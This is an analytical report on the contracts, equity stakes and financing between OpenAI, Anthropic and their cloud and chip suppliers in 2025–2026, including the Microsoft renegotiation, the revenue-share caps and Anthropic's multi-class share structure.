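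OpenAI gained several smaller freedoms. It could sell products other than its API on any cloud, and it could offer the API to US national security agencies whichever cloud they used. Microsoft's licence no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware. OpenAI could also publish the weights of models that met certain capability criteria. A lab that owned its technology outright would not need a supplier's agreement for any of this.

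### April 2026: sales on any cloud

Most customers could still get the API only through Microsoft's cloud or from OpenAI directly. In April 2026 OpenAI's head of revenue, Denise Dresser, wrote in an internal memo that the original partnership had limited the company's ability to reach business customers, Quartz reported.

In February, Amazon had already promised to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and had become the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share* cites a *Financial Times* report that Microsoft considered suing both companies for breaching its exclusive rights. The October terms allowed OpenAI to sell most products on any cloud but kept the API on Azure, so the dispute was probably about whether Frontier counted as part of the API.

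Microsoft never sued, and it had good reasons not to. OpenAI accounted for about $280 billion, or 45%, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, and Microsoft owned more than a quarter of the company. Winning in court could have damaged its largest cloud customer and reduced the value of its stake. Foley concluded that Microsoft seemed to be officially approving what was already happening when it signed the new agreement.

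Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft remains its "primary cloud partner", and new products ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support them. The companies did not say how long other providers must wait. A six-month wait might persuade many of Amazon's customers to use Azure instead, though a wait of one day would make little difference to them.

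Microsoft gave up exclusivity and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of its sales of OpenAI products on Azure, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI must keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue until 2030, up to a total cap. The deal gives OpenAI access to more customers and makes the payments Microsoft receives more predictable.

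| Dimension | Before 2025 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity and board rights | Veto over major decisions, no board vote | No announced change | About 27% of the new company | No announced change |
| Compute sourcing | Microsoft only | Right of first refusal on new capacity | No right of first refusal, but $250 billion more of Azure purchases | Microsoft remains primary cloud partner |
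| Intellectual-property rights | Exclusive licence until 2030 or AGI | No announced change | Exclusive until AGI; access to models and products until 2032, even after AGI | Non-exclusive licence until 2032 |
| Revenue sharing | 20% to Microsoft until 2030 | Payments continue both ways | OpenAI pays until a panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays until 2030 or a total cap; Microsoft pays nothing |
| Distribution | No sales through rival clouds | API exclusive to Azure | API mostly on Azure, other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but Azure first |
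| Exit options | Merger, restructuring or dissolution needs consent | No announced change | Microsoft consents to the restructuring | No announced change |

### Who controls the most capable models

Under the original AGI clause, OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's right to its newest models by declaring on its own that it had achieved AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would do so too early. The 2023 profit test had made an early declaration harder, but Microsoft still had much to lose.

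The October 2025 agreement removed most of that risk, mainly by extending Microsoft's licence to models that OpenAI built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". It also required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but Microsoft would have kept its licence to the models.

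In April 2026 the companies ended the exclusive rights immediately and made the revenue share independent of OpenAI's technical progress. One part of the AGI clause may survive, because the companies announced no change to it in April. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft has access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first.

Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, however capable they become. Its rights cover the models' weights, their architecture, and the code for running them and training them further. The companies have not said publicly what the safety guardrails are or who decides whether they are adequate.

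These rights matter most if OpenAI wants to withdraw a model, for example after discovering a dangerous flaw. OpenAI can remove the model from ChatGPT on its own, but Microsoft may be able to keep running it in Copilot unless the unpublished terms require Microsoft to stop.

OpenAI has slightly more control over models it never releases. The October agreement treats models intended only for research or internal use as part of OpenAI's research, so Microsoft's right to them ends by 2030, or earlier if the panel verifies AGI. Until then, OpenAI may not be able to keep a model from Microsoft just by not selling it.

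Microsoft can also build on OpenAI's technology. The October terms allowed it to use that technology to develop AGI, but limited the computing power behind such models until OpenAI declared AGI. The limit was far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time. On its earnings call in April 2026, Microsoft told investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to evaluate its products and cut its costs.

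There was a good argument for ending the AGI clause, because it biased a scientific judgment by giving OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. But it was also the only known term that could have kept OpenAI's most powerful models from Microsoft. The clause was becoming more useful when OpenAI gave it up, since by 2026 OpenAI had other suppliers that could run those models.

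### What the revenue share costs

*OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners* (Muppidi, Holmes and Palazzolo) reported that the original agreement entitled Microsoft to 20% of OpenAI's revenue through 2030. The 2030 end date supports the moderate rating for revenue sharing in 2023. A CNBC source cited by Quartz said the rate was still 20% after the April 2026 agreement.

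OpenAI's revenue in the quarter to September 2026 was about $10 billion, according to The Next Web. At 20%, Microsoft's share of that would be about $2 billion. Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the same quarter, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). The details of that revenue are unclear, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). But Microsoft's annual figure for OpenAI includes revenue-share payments, and if the quarterly figure does too, about $8 billion of it came from cloud computing and other services.

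This split is an estimate, because the October agreement spread the revenue-share payments over a longer period and Microsoft may not record them in the quarter when OpenAI makes its sales. Still, OpenAI's bill for services was probably about four times its revenue share, so OpenAI would owe Microsoft most of the money even if Microsoft waived the revenue share.

The $10 billion Microsoft charged OpenAI was about as much as OpenAI's customers paid it in total. OpenAI therefore had to pay its staff and other suppliers with money from other sources, mainly investors.

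Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in sales to OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with US regulators. That averages $6 billion a quarter, so the September quarter was about two-thirds higher. By the end of June, Microsoft had invested $11.9 billion in OpenAI since 2019, out of a promised $13 billion. The year's sales were about twice that investment, although Microsoft had to build and run data centres to earn them. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June, about three months of average sales.

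The companies have not published the size of the cap on the revenue share. The Information reported in May 2026 that the cap was $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters repeated the figure in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) but could not verify it.

If that figure is right, OpenAI reaches the cap after $190 billion of sales. If the count began in April 2026 and OpenAI's revenue stayed at $10 billion a quarter, it would pay $2 billion in each of the 19 quarters to the end of 2030. That comes to exactly $38 billion, so the cap would save OpenAI money only if its revenue grew. The table below is based on annual revenue rising by half each year from $40 billion.

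| Period | OpenAI's revenue | 20% share | Total without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2026 | $30 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| 2027 | $60 billion | $12 billion | $18 billion |
| 2028 | $90 billion | $18 billion | $36 billion |
| 2029 | $135 billion | $27 billion | $63 billion |
| 2030 | $202.5 billion | $40.5 billion | $103.5 billion |

In this example, OpenAI would reach the cap in January 2029 and save $65.5 billion by the end of 2030. Its average rate over the whole period would be about 7%. If the cap also counts payments from before April 2026, OpenAI would reach it sooner.

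The cap may have given OpenAI the reduction it wanted. During the negotiations, OpenAI told some shareholders that the percentage it paid Microsoft would drop considerably, according to Muppidi and colleagues. The stated percentage never changed, but a cap has much the same effect for a fast-growing company. Reuters noted that the cap could also help OpenAI sell its shares to the public, because new investors would know the most that Microsoft could receive.

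The main benefit for Microsoft is a more certain revenue share. Under the October terms, a verified declaration of AGI could have ended the payments early. Microsoft now receives them regardless of what technology OpenAI develops, as long as OpenAI keeps making sales.

### Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

OpenAI provided about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the September 2026 quarter. Bishop reported that this was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences for PCs and its Surface devices. In the previous financial year, the share was about 7%, or $24.1 billion out of $331.8 billion.

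Microsoft's AI business depends much more heavily on OpenAI. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) bases its estimate on Microsoft's filings. The estimate is rough because Microsoft does not publish its AI revenue for a full year. In April 2026 Nadella said that the AI business had passed an annual rate of $37 billion (Neowin, *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*, 2026), but Microsoft did not update that number with its next results (界面, *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI*, 2026).

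Dividing $24.1 billion by $37 billion puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at 65%. But the $37 billion is one quarter's sales projected over a whole year, and because the business is growing, that quarter was probably above the year's average. If Microsoft's actual AI revenue for the year was about $34 billion, OpenAI's share was about 70%. The estimate also depends on Microsoft counting everything it earns from OpenAI as AI revenue.

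Microsoft could probably replace some of this income while chips are scarce. OpenAI's orders for future years are a greater risk. If OpenAI could not pay for them, Microsoft might have to find new customers for a lot of capacity at once.

Nadella worried about this dependence as early as 2022, and Microsoft has since found some alternatives. Its Copilot products use Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's, and it has developed its own models, called MAI. In April 2026 Microsoft said these models were already generating images in Bing and PowerPoint, and that it was preparing to use one for transcription in Copilot and Teams. It reported that the transcription model used chips 67% more efficiently and that an image model was up to 260% more efficient.

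These models reduce Microsoft's costs, but transcription and image generation are narrow tasks, so the models aren't evidence that Microsoft could replace OpenAI's best general-purpose models. Anthropic's models are a more convincing substitute, but using them means depending on another outside lab. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, saw the April agreement as part of Microsoft's effort to reduce its exposure to OpenAI. He thought Microsoft could now choose the best available models, while OpenAI would have to keep producing the best ones to attract cloud providers.

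OpenAI needs Microsoft's data centres to serve its customers every day, so it would feel a sudden break sooner than Microsoft would. But Microsoft is counting on OpenAI for future sales and needs it to keep growing and paying its bills. That makes such a break unlikely, and probably helps explain why Microsoft negotiated over the Amazon deal when it could have sued.

### OpenAI's independence from Microsoft in late 2026

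| Dimension | End of 2023 | Late 2026 | Reason for the current rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity and board rights | Strong | Moderate, with low confidence | A stake of about 25% and no known board seat, but the veto may survive |
| Compute sourcing | Strong | Moderate | Microsoft is still the main supplier, but OpenAI has others |
| Intellectual-property rights | Strong | Strong | Microsoft can use and build on the models until 2032 |
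| Revenue sharing | Moderate | Moderate | 20% of revenue, with an end date and a cap |
| Distribution | Moderate | Moderate | Sales on any cloud, but products ship first on Azure |
| Exit options | Strong | Moderate, with low confidence | OpenAI has restructured, but leaving would be very expensive |

OpenAI's position improved most in where it can get computing power. At the September quarter's pace, it would spend about $32 billion a year on Microsoft's services. Epoch AI put OpenAI's total compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, so Microsoft probably still supplies at least half of its computing power. OpenAI would struggle to replace that supply quickly, but it could keep part of its business running on other clouds.

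Leaving Microsoft would be expensive for OpenAI mainly because it has agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. At $32 billion a year, OpenAI would need almost eight years to spend that much. The companies have not published the deadline or the penalty for buying less.

Distribution keeps its moderate rating even though OpenAI can now offer its API to most customers through Amazon or Google, which it could not do before April 2026. If Azure's head start turns out to be only a few days, the constraint is closer to weak.

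The equity rating is the least certain. Microsoft reported that new share sales and the restructuring had reduced its stake in OpenAI to about 25% by June 2026. It accounts for the stake by the equity method, which US companies generally use when they have significant influence over a business but do not control it. It also disclosed that its rights in a liquidation differ from its ownership share, so its claim on OpenAI is not simply 25%. Neither the October nor the April announcement included anything about the old veto. If Microsoft kept it, the constraints on equity and exit options are both still strong.

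## OpenAI's other investor-suppliers: Amazon, Nvidia, AMD and Oracle

While OpenAI was renegotiating with Microsoft, it signed large deals with four other suppliers. The deals gave it alternatives to Microsoft, but most also committed it to years of payments. The table lists the main terms as the companies first announced or later revised them. A data centre's size is usually measured in gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

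| Supplier | What OpenAI gets | What OpenAI promises | Supplier's stake in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud capacity and up to $50 billion for new shares | $138 billion of cloud purchases | About 2%, or 6% once Amazon pays in full |
| Nvidia | Chips, $30 billion for new shares, and guarantees of up to $105 billion | One large site almost entirely for Nvidia hardware | About 3.5% |
| AMD | Chips, and the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares | To install 6 GW of AMD chips | None disclosed |
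| Oracle | Up to 4.5 GW of data-centre capacity | More than $300 billion over about five years | None disclosed |

The percentages are estimates based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in 2026.

### Amazon: $15 billion now, $35 billion on conditions

Amazon bought $15 billion of OpenAI's preferred shares in the first quarter of 2026 and may buy another $35 billion worth at any time. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), it must buy the additional shares once OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists its shares in the United States, whichever comes first. Amazon blacked out the milestones in the public copy of the contract.

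Under that contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), both parts of the investment work out at about $688 a share. Because the price is fixed, Amazon can wait and still buy at about $688 if OpenAI becomes more valuable. OpenAI gets some protection in return, because a listing would oblige Amazon to pay the same price even if the shares were worth less.

The $35 billion also depends on the companies' commercial relationship. Amazon's obligation to pay ends if either side validly terminates their joint collaboration agreement, which makes services using OpenAI's models available to Amazon and its cloud customers. A serious dispute over distribution could therefore cost OpenAI $35 billion, which gives Amazon practical influence until it has paid. Amazon blacked out further conditions under the heading "Commercial Agreements".

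Amazon does not have to pay if OpenAI is insolvent or has agreed to sell itself. If OpenAI is being sold, Amazon could still buy its shares at $688 each shortly before the deal closed, and would profit if the sale price was higher. The letter gives Amazon no veto over a sale, but the companies have not published their separate agreement on investors' rights.

Amazon's shares probably carry votes, because OpenAI has a separate class labelled "Series C-NV", which appears to be the non-voting version. The votes would give Amazon little formal control, because it would own only about 6% of the company and OpenAI's non-profit foundation has had the right to appoint the directors since the 2025 restructuring.

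OpenAI's payments to Amazon are much larger than Amazon's investment. OpenAI (2026) announced it was adding $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion cloud contract. Spread evenly over eight years, the total would be about $17 billion a year, so Amazon's full $50 billion investment would cover almost three years of OpenAI's bills.

The expansion includes about 2 GW of Trainium, the AI chip that Amazon designs. Amazon says OpenAI's use of it will start to grow in 2027. Amazon (2026) also told shareholders in its first-quarter report that the contract includes obligations on the chips' performance. These presumably protect OpenAI if Trainium performs worse than promised, but neither company has published them.

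Amazon has the right to distribute Frontier, and its developers can adapt OpenAI's models for Amazon's consumer products. The two companies are also building a service on Amazon's cloud that lets OpenAI's models keep context and remember earlier work. The announced terms do not include the models' weights or a right to build new models from them, so Amazon's known rights to OpenAI's technology are much narrower than Microsoft's.

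### Nvidia: from a $100 billion plan to a guarantee

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. A letter of intent usually doesn't bind either party to complete the deal. Two months later Nvidia still listed the 10 GW partnership among its quarterly highlights.

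In February 2026, Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI as part of a $110 billion funding round with Amazon and SoftBank, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*. This was less than a third of the sum originally planned, but the new terms may have left OpenAI freer to choose its chips. The first plan would have paid OpenAI more for every gigawatt of Nvidia chips it installed, and the companies announced no such schedule for the new investment.

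In August 2026 Nvidia also agreed to guarantee part of an OpenAI affiliate's rent and power payments for data-centre capacity, up to a total of $105 billion (Nvidia, 2026). The affiliate is leasing about 4.25 GW in Pike County, Ohio, from the developer SB Energy. Nvidia must pay if the affiliate defaults in certain ways. The guarantees generally take effect one construction phase at a time, as each lease begins. The first of the nine phases is due in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028.

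In exchange, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. The guarantee should make the leases easier for SB Energy to finance, because lenders can rely partly on Nvidia's credit as well as OpenAI's. But OpenAI gives up most of its choice of chips there, and each lease runs for 20 years. Nvidia's guarantee ends early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia did not disclose whether the restriction on other companies' chips would also end then.

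### AMD gives OpenAI shares, and Oracle sends a bill

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in general-purpose AI chips, offered OpenAI a stake to win its business. In October 2025 the companies announced that OpenAI would install 6 GW of AMD's chips, starting with 1 GW in the second half of 2026. AMD issued OpenAI warrants, which give it the right to buy up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of AMD, at one cent each.

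OpenAI earns the warrants in batches. The first depends on AMD delivering the first gigawatt, and the others depend on further purchases and on AMD's share price. The last batch requires the share price to reach $600. At that price, the 160 million shares covered by the warrants would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt.

OpenAI still has to pay for the chips, so the warrants are in effect a discount that AMD gives in the form of shares. The published terms give AMD no stake in OpenAI, board seat or right to its models. If OpenAI stopped buying, it would lose the warrants it had not yet earned, but the published terms include no other penalty. The AMD deal is the least restrictive of the four arrangements, although OpenAI gets the full discount only if it buys all 6 GW of chips.

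Oracle's deal is closer to an ordinary rental contract. In September 2025 OpenAI described the partnership, which covers up to 4.5 GW in the United States, as worth more than $300 billion over five years. Oracle helped to fund the Stargate venture but has disclosed no shares in OpenAI, so it has no shareholder rights there. It also has less reason than an investor to accept late payment, because it would gain nothing from a rise in OpenAI's value. The companies have not published the minimum payments or the terms for ending the contract.

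### How a second supplier adds bargaining power

A lab with two suppliers can threaten to move its work from one to the other. The threat is credible if the second supplier has spare chips, the lab's software runs on them, and the lab would save money by moving. The first supplier then has a reason to cut its price or drop a restriction before the lab leaves.

OpenAI's dispute with Microsoft over Amazon is the best available example. Microsoft objected to the Amazon deal in February 2026 and gave up its exclusive rights two months later. Amazon's offer was probably not the only reason. The analyst Wes Miller, quoted by Foley, thought the new terms would also help distract regulators who were worried about Microsoft locking customers in. But without Amazon, OpenAI would have had much less to gain by pressing for the change.

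Minimum payments weaken this kind of threat. Suppose a lab must pay a supplier at least $10 billion a year and currently uses $12 billion of capacity. It can save money by moving up to $2 billion of work elsewhere, but it would pay twice for any work it moved beyond that. A fast-growing lab can still bargain over where its new work goes, but a lab that has stopped growing has little new work to offer and still owes every supplier the minimum payment.

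OpenAI has committed to spend about $690 billion with Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, including $250 billion on Microsoft's Azure. The Oracle contract averages $60 billion a year and the Amazon contract about $17 billion. With Microsoft's services at their rate in the September 2026 quarter, about $32 billion a year, the three would cost $109 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue in that quarter was equivalent to $40 billion a year. The contracts will not all reach their average at once, and OpenAI expects to grow, but its revenue must grow a great deal to pay for what it has ordered.

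These bills affect safety decisions too. None of the four suppliers has a published right to stop OpenAI from delaying a model. But at $109 billion a year, OpenAI would owe about $9 billion for computing during each month of delay, whether or not the new model was earning anything.

Software also makes it harder to switch chips. Nvidia's chips, AMD's chips and Trainium each need their own low-level code, so engineers have to rewrite and test parts of a model's software before it runs well on a different kind. OpenAI reduced this problem by developing Triton, a programming language that works on both Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Moving the work of answering customers is generally easier than moving a training run that has already started, so OpenAI can bargain more easily over the chips that serve ChatGPT than over those that train its next model.

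Amazon and Nvidia have also invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. At the end of March 2026, Amazon valued its holdings in Anthropic at about $74 billion, five times what it had paid for its OpenAI shares, and it has since promised Anthropic up to 5 GW of capacity. If chips ran short, Amazon would have a financial reason to favour Anthropic where its contracts allowed.

OpenAI has more suppliers than it had in 2023, and the growth of other labs has also made it less important to Nvidia, its largest chip supplier. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2026 that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout" and that several were now expanding in parallel, according to Nvidia. He was promoting his company's results, but its quarterly revenue had doubled to $96.2 billion over that year, which is consistent with wider demand.

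On balance, OpenAI is freer than it was with Microsoft alone. But adding suppliers has freed it less than one might expect, because leaving several of them at once would be expensive.

### Whether OpenAI and its suppliers would fail together

Critics of these deals worry that a supplier which invests in its customer could lose both its investment and its sales if the customer fails. If OpenAI could not pay its bills, Amazon and Nvidia would lose a customer as well as money on their OpenAI shares, and Nvidia might have to pay OpenAI's rent in Ohio. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* similarly says that Nvidia's commitments secure demand but increase its exposure to customers that cannot pay.

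Future orders make the problem larger. OpenAI's $138 billion contract equals about 38% of the $364 billion in long-term orders that Amazon reported at the end of March 2026, if that total includes the whole contract. OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog was even larger. If OpenAI failed, several suppliers would need new customers at the same time, probably in a market that had just lost confidence in AI.

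The AMD deal can amplify gains and losses in a similar way. OpenAI's orders help raise AMD's share price, which makes the warrants more valuable and helps OpenAI pay for more chips. If OpenAI cut its orders, AMD's shares would probably fall, leaving OpenAI less able to pay just when it needed the money.

Defenders can reply that the companies do not pay all the money upfront. Under the Ohio guarantee, Nvidia owes nothing for a phase until the lease for that phase begins, and its exposure should shrink over the 20 years. OpenAI can use AMD's warrants only as it buys chips and AMD's share price rises. If OpenAI becomes insolvent, Amazon can keep any part of the $35 billion it has not yet paid. Nvidia's $100 billion plan also shrank to $30 billion before most of the money was due.

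This reply is persuasive for Nvidia and Amazon. Nvidia earned $59.7 billion in the quarter to July 2026, so even the full $105 billion guarantee would cost it less than two quarters of profit at that rate. The reply is weaker for Oracle, which is much smaller and has to build data centres before OpenAI pays to use them. Early in 2026, Oracle planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year by borrowing and selling shares, partly to build capacity for OpenAI. Staging also helps less once a phase is complete, because the building and its debts remain if the tenant leaves.

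The conditions that protect suppliers also make their support less reliable for OpenAI. Amazon's $35 billion would be unavailable when OpenAI needed it most. OpenAI's failure would hurt its largest suppliers but probably not ruin them, whereas OpenAI might not survive if several withheld money or capacity at once.

### The delayed share listing

Selling shares to the public could give OpenAI money that does not come from a supplier. In June 2026 it announced that it had filed confidentially for a listing. A confidential filing lets regulators review a company's documents before investors see them. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion at the time, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

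*OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that by the end of that month OpenAI was considering delaying its IPO until 2027 because Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that he cited the work needed on safety and on cooperation between the industry and governments. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) also reported that market conditions were not the cause. Valuation and safety could both have been reasons for the delay, though a chief executive would rather cite safety than failure to get the valuation he wanted. In early December 2026 OpenAI was still private and was expected to list in 2027.

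If OpenAI listed at a valuation of $1 trillion and sold new shares worth 5% of the company, it would raise $50 billion. That is about as much as it committed to spend on computing in 2026 alone, so it would still need other finance. But it could spend the money with any supplier, and public investors would be unlikely to ask for exclusive rights to its products.

A listing would also weaken some of the suppliers' influence. Amazon would have to pay the rest of its $35 billion within weeks of OpenAI's public filing if the other conditions were met. It could then no longer withhold the money in a dispute. At a $1 trillion valuation, the shares it gets for this money would be worth about $41 billion, so Amazon would have little reason to object. More capital could help OpenAI earn the credit rating that would end Nvidia's guarantee.

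But a listed OpenAI would have to answer to public shareholders, who might dislike an expensive delay as much as any supplier would. However, if OpenAI has neither listed nor met the milestones by 31 December 2028, Amazon can keep any of the $35 billion it has not yet invested.

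## Anthropic's owners: large stakes without votes

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, while OpenAI was still putting off its own listing. Anthropic's listing documents disclose many of the terms on which its compute partners own and finance it, whereas OpenAI and its partners have kept most of theirs private. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but neither has ordinary voting rights.

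### How much Amazon and Google own

On 19 November, the first day of trading, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports these figures from the final prospectus in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Both companies hold only Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock. At the offer price of $83 a share, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion.

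Earlier filings gave slightly different figures. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) cites stakes of 14.7% and 13.7% from a filing on 17 November, when Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Anthropic then raised the price and increased the sale to 980 million shares. The larger sale diluted every existing owner, and the higher price meant Google's latest $10 billion bought fewer shares. The final percentages leave out another 147 million shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Those shares reduce each stake by less than 0.2 percentage points.

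### How Amazon's notes turn into shares

Amazon first invested in Anthropic by lending it $8 billion through convertible notes from 2023 to 2025. The companies set the conversion price when Anthropic was worth far less, at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share depending on the year. A million dollars lent at $5.05 converts into about 198,000 shares, worth $16.4 million at the offer price. The same sum lent at $2.09 converts into shares worth $39.7 million.

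In October 2026 Amazon still had $6.2 billion of unconverted notes, according to Zinner. These could be converted into 1.84 billion shares, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Amazon converted some of them when Anthropic listed. It now owns 1.94 billion shares and would own 3.48 billion if it converted the rest, so it seems to have converted notes for about 300 million shares and kept notes for the other 1.54 billion. Converting those would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6% and add about $128 billion to the stake's value at the offer price.

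### Caps that the investors can waive

Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap. The caps therefore give Anthropic little protection from an investor that wants a larger stake. They are more useful to the investors, which may want to keep their stakes below a certain size for accounting reasons or to avoid attention from competition authorities. Amazon chose not to waive its cap for the listing.

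Amazon's notes can convert into shares only while its stake stays at or below 12%. Its current 14.6% does not breach that cap, because the cap does not force Amazon to sell shares it already owns.

Some of the notes did convert at the listing, so unless Amazon made an exception for them, its stake must have been 12% or less as the contract counts it. The contract most likely divides by a larger total than the prospectus does. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the roughly 13.3 billion shares outstanding, but they would be 12% of 16.2 billion. Anthropic's reported valuation of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, presumably because it includes shares that employees and noteholders have yet to receive. Counting enough of those shares would bring Amazon's stake down to 12%. The contract might instead leave out some of Amazon's shares.

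The caps also do not limit how much the partners can invest. If a cap stops an investment from becoming shares, Anthropic keeps the money as an interest-free loan.

### What happens to the votes when a partner sells

Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic but have no ordinary votes, because its shares are Class N. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Class N share generally becomes a Class A share, with one vote, when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon cannot gain votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary.

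Class N shares do carry votes where the law requires them. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law generally gives a class of shareholders its own vote on a charter amendment that would worsen its rights. Amazon and Google together own 3.7 billion Class N shares, probably most of the class, so they could block such an amendment. This power gives them no say over products, safety policy or the choice of directors.

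### Who controls the company

Anthropic has five classes of stock, which separate ownership from control.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Suppliers and other business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
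| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they own about 1.7 billion, fewer than Amazon. They still control most shareholder votes because they vote the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes however much stock Anthropic issues. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which will not reduce this control. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders.

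Anthropic's leaders had never had these extra votes before, The Information reported in August 2026 in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, and the aim was to insulate them from outside shareholders. Investors also lost a board seat. Until the listing, holders of voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The general vote, which the founders control, now fills that seat and two others.

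The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors and can generally remove them. Anthropic set it up as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke is also a trustee. The trustees choose new trustees for one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Most of the trust's power therefore comes from choosing directors.

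### How the founders or the trust could lose control

The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their joint company. Class A shareholders would then decide the general vote. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic would also divide its directors into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to replace them.

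Amazon and Google would still have no votes at that point, but their choice of buyer would matter more. If Amazon sold its whole stake to one outside company, that company would become a very large voting shareholder. It could not outvote the founders while the Class F share exists, but without that share it could strongly influence three board seats. The trust would still fill the other four.

The trust's share has no end date, but the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They would not need any supplier's agreement. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the trust consented and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. If the share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the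 rules on the company's public benefit purpose.

These arrangements protect Anthropic from its suppliers by giving a great deal of power to seven founders and a handful of trustees. Even if Amazon and Google cannot overrule them, the founders and trustees may not use that power well.

### Influence through money not yet paid

Suppliers that have promised Anthropic money but not yet paid it have some influence without votes, as Amazon does at OpenAI through its conditional $35 billion. Four suppliers had such arrangements with Anthropic after the listing.

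| Supplier | Further financing | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Computing capacity reaches agreed levels |
| Google | Up to $10 billion, until December 2030 | Revenue targets and terms in other compute contracts |
| AMD | Up to $2.5 billion | Anthropic receives and installs AMD's chips |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in notes | Covers only rent on Broadcom's own equipment |

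Google's conditions are the most clearly connected to Anthropic's decisions about its models. Anthropic's first public filing put Google's remaining funding at $20 billion, and Google then bought shares at the listing, which reduced that to $10 billion. Google can defer the funding tied to revenue targets, which cover the previous twelve months and which Anthropic has exceeded so far. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons and missed a target, it would lose the sales and might also have to wait for Google's money. Outsiders cannot judge how likely this is because Anthropic blacked out the targets, as Rijo reported.

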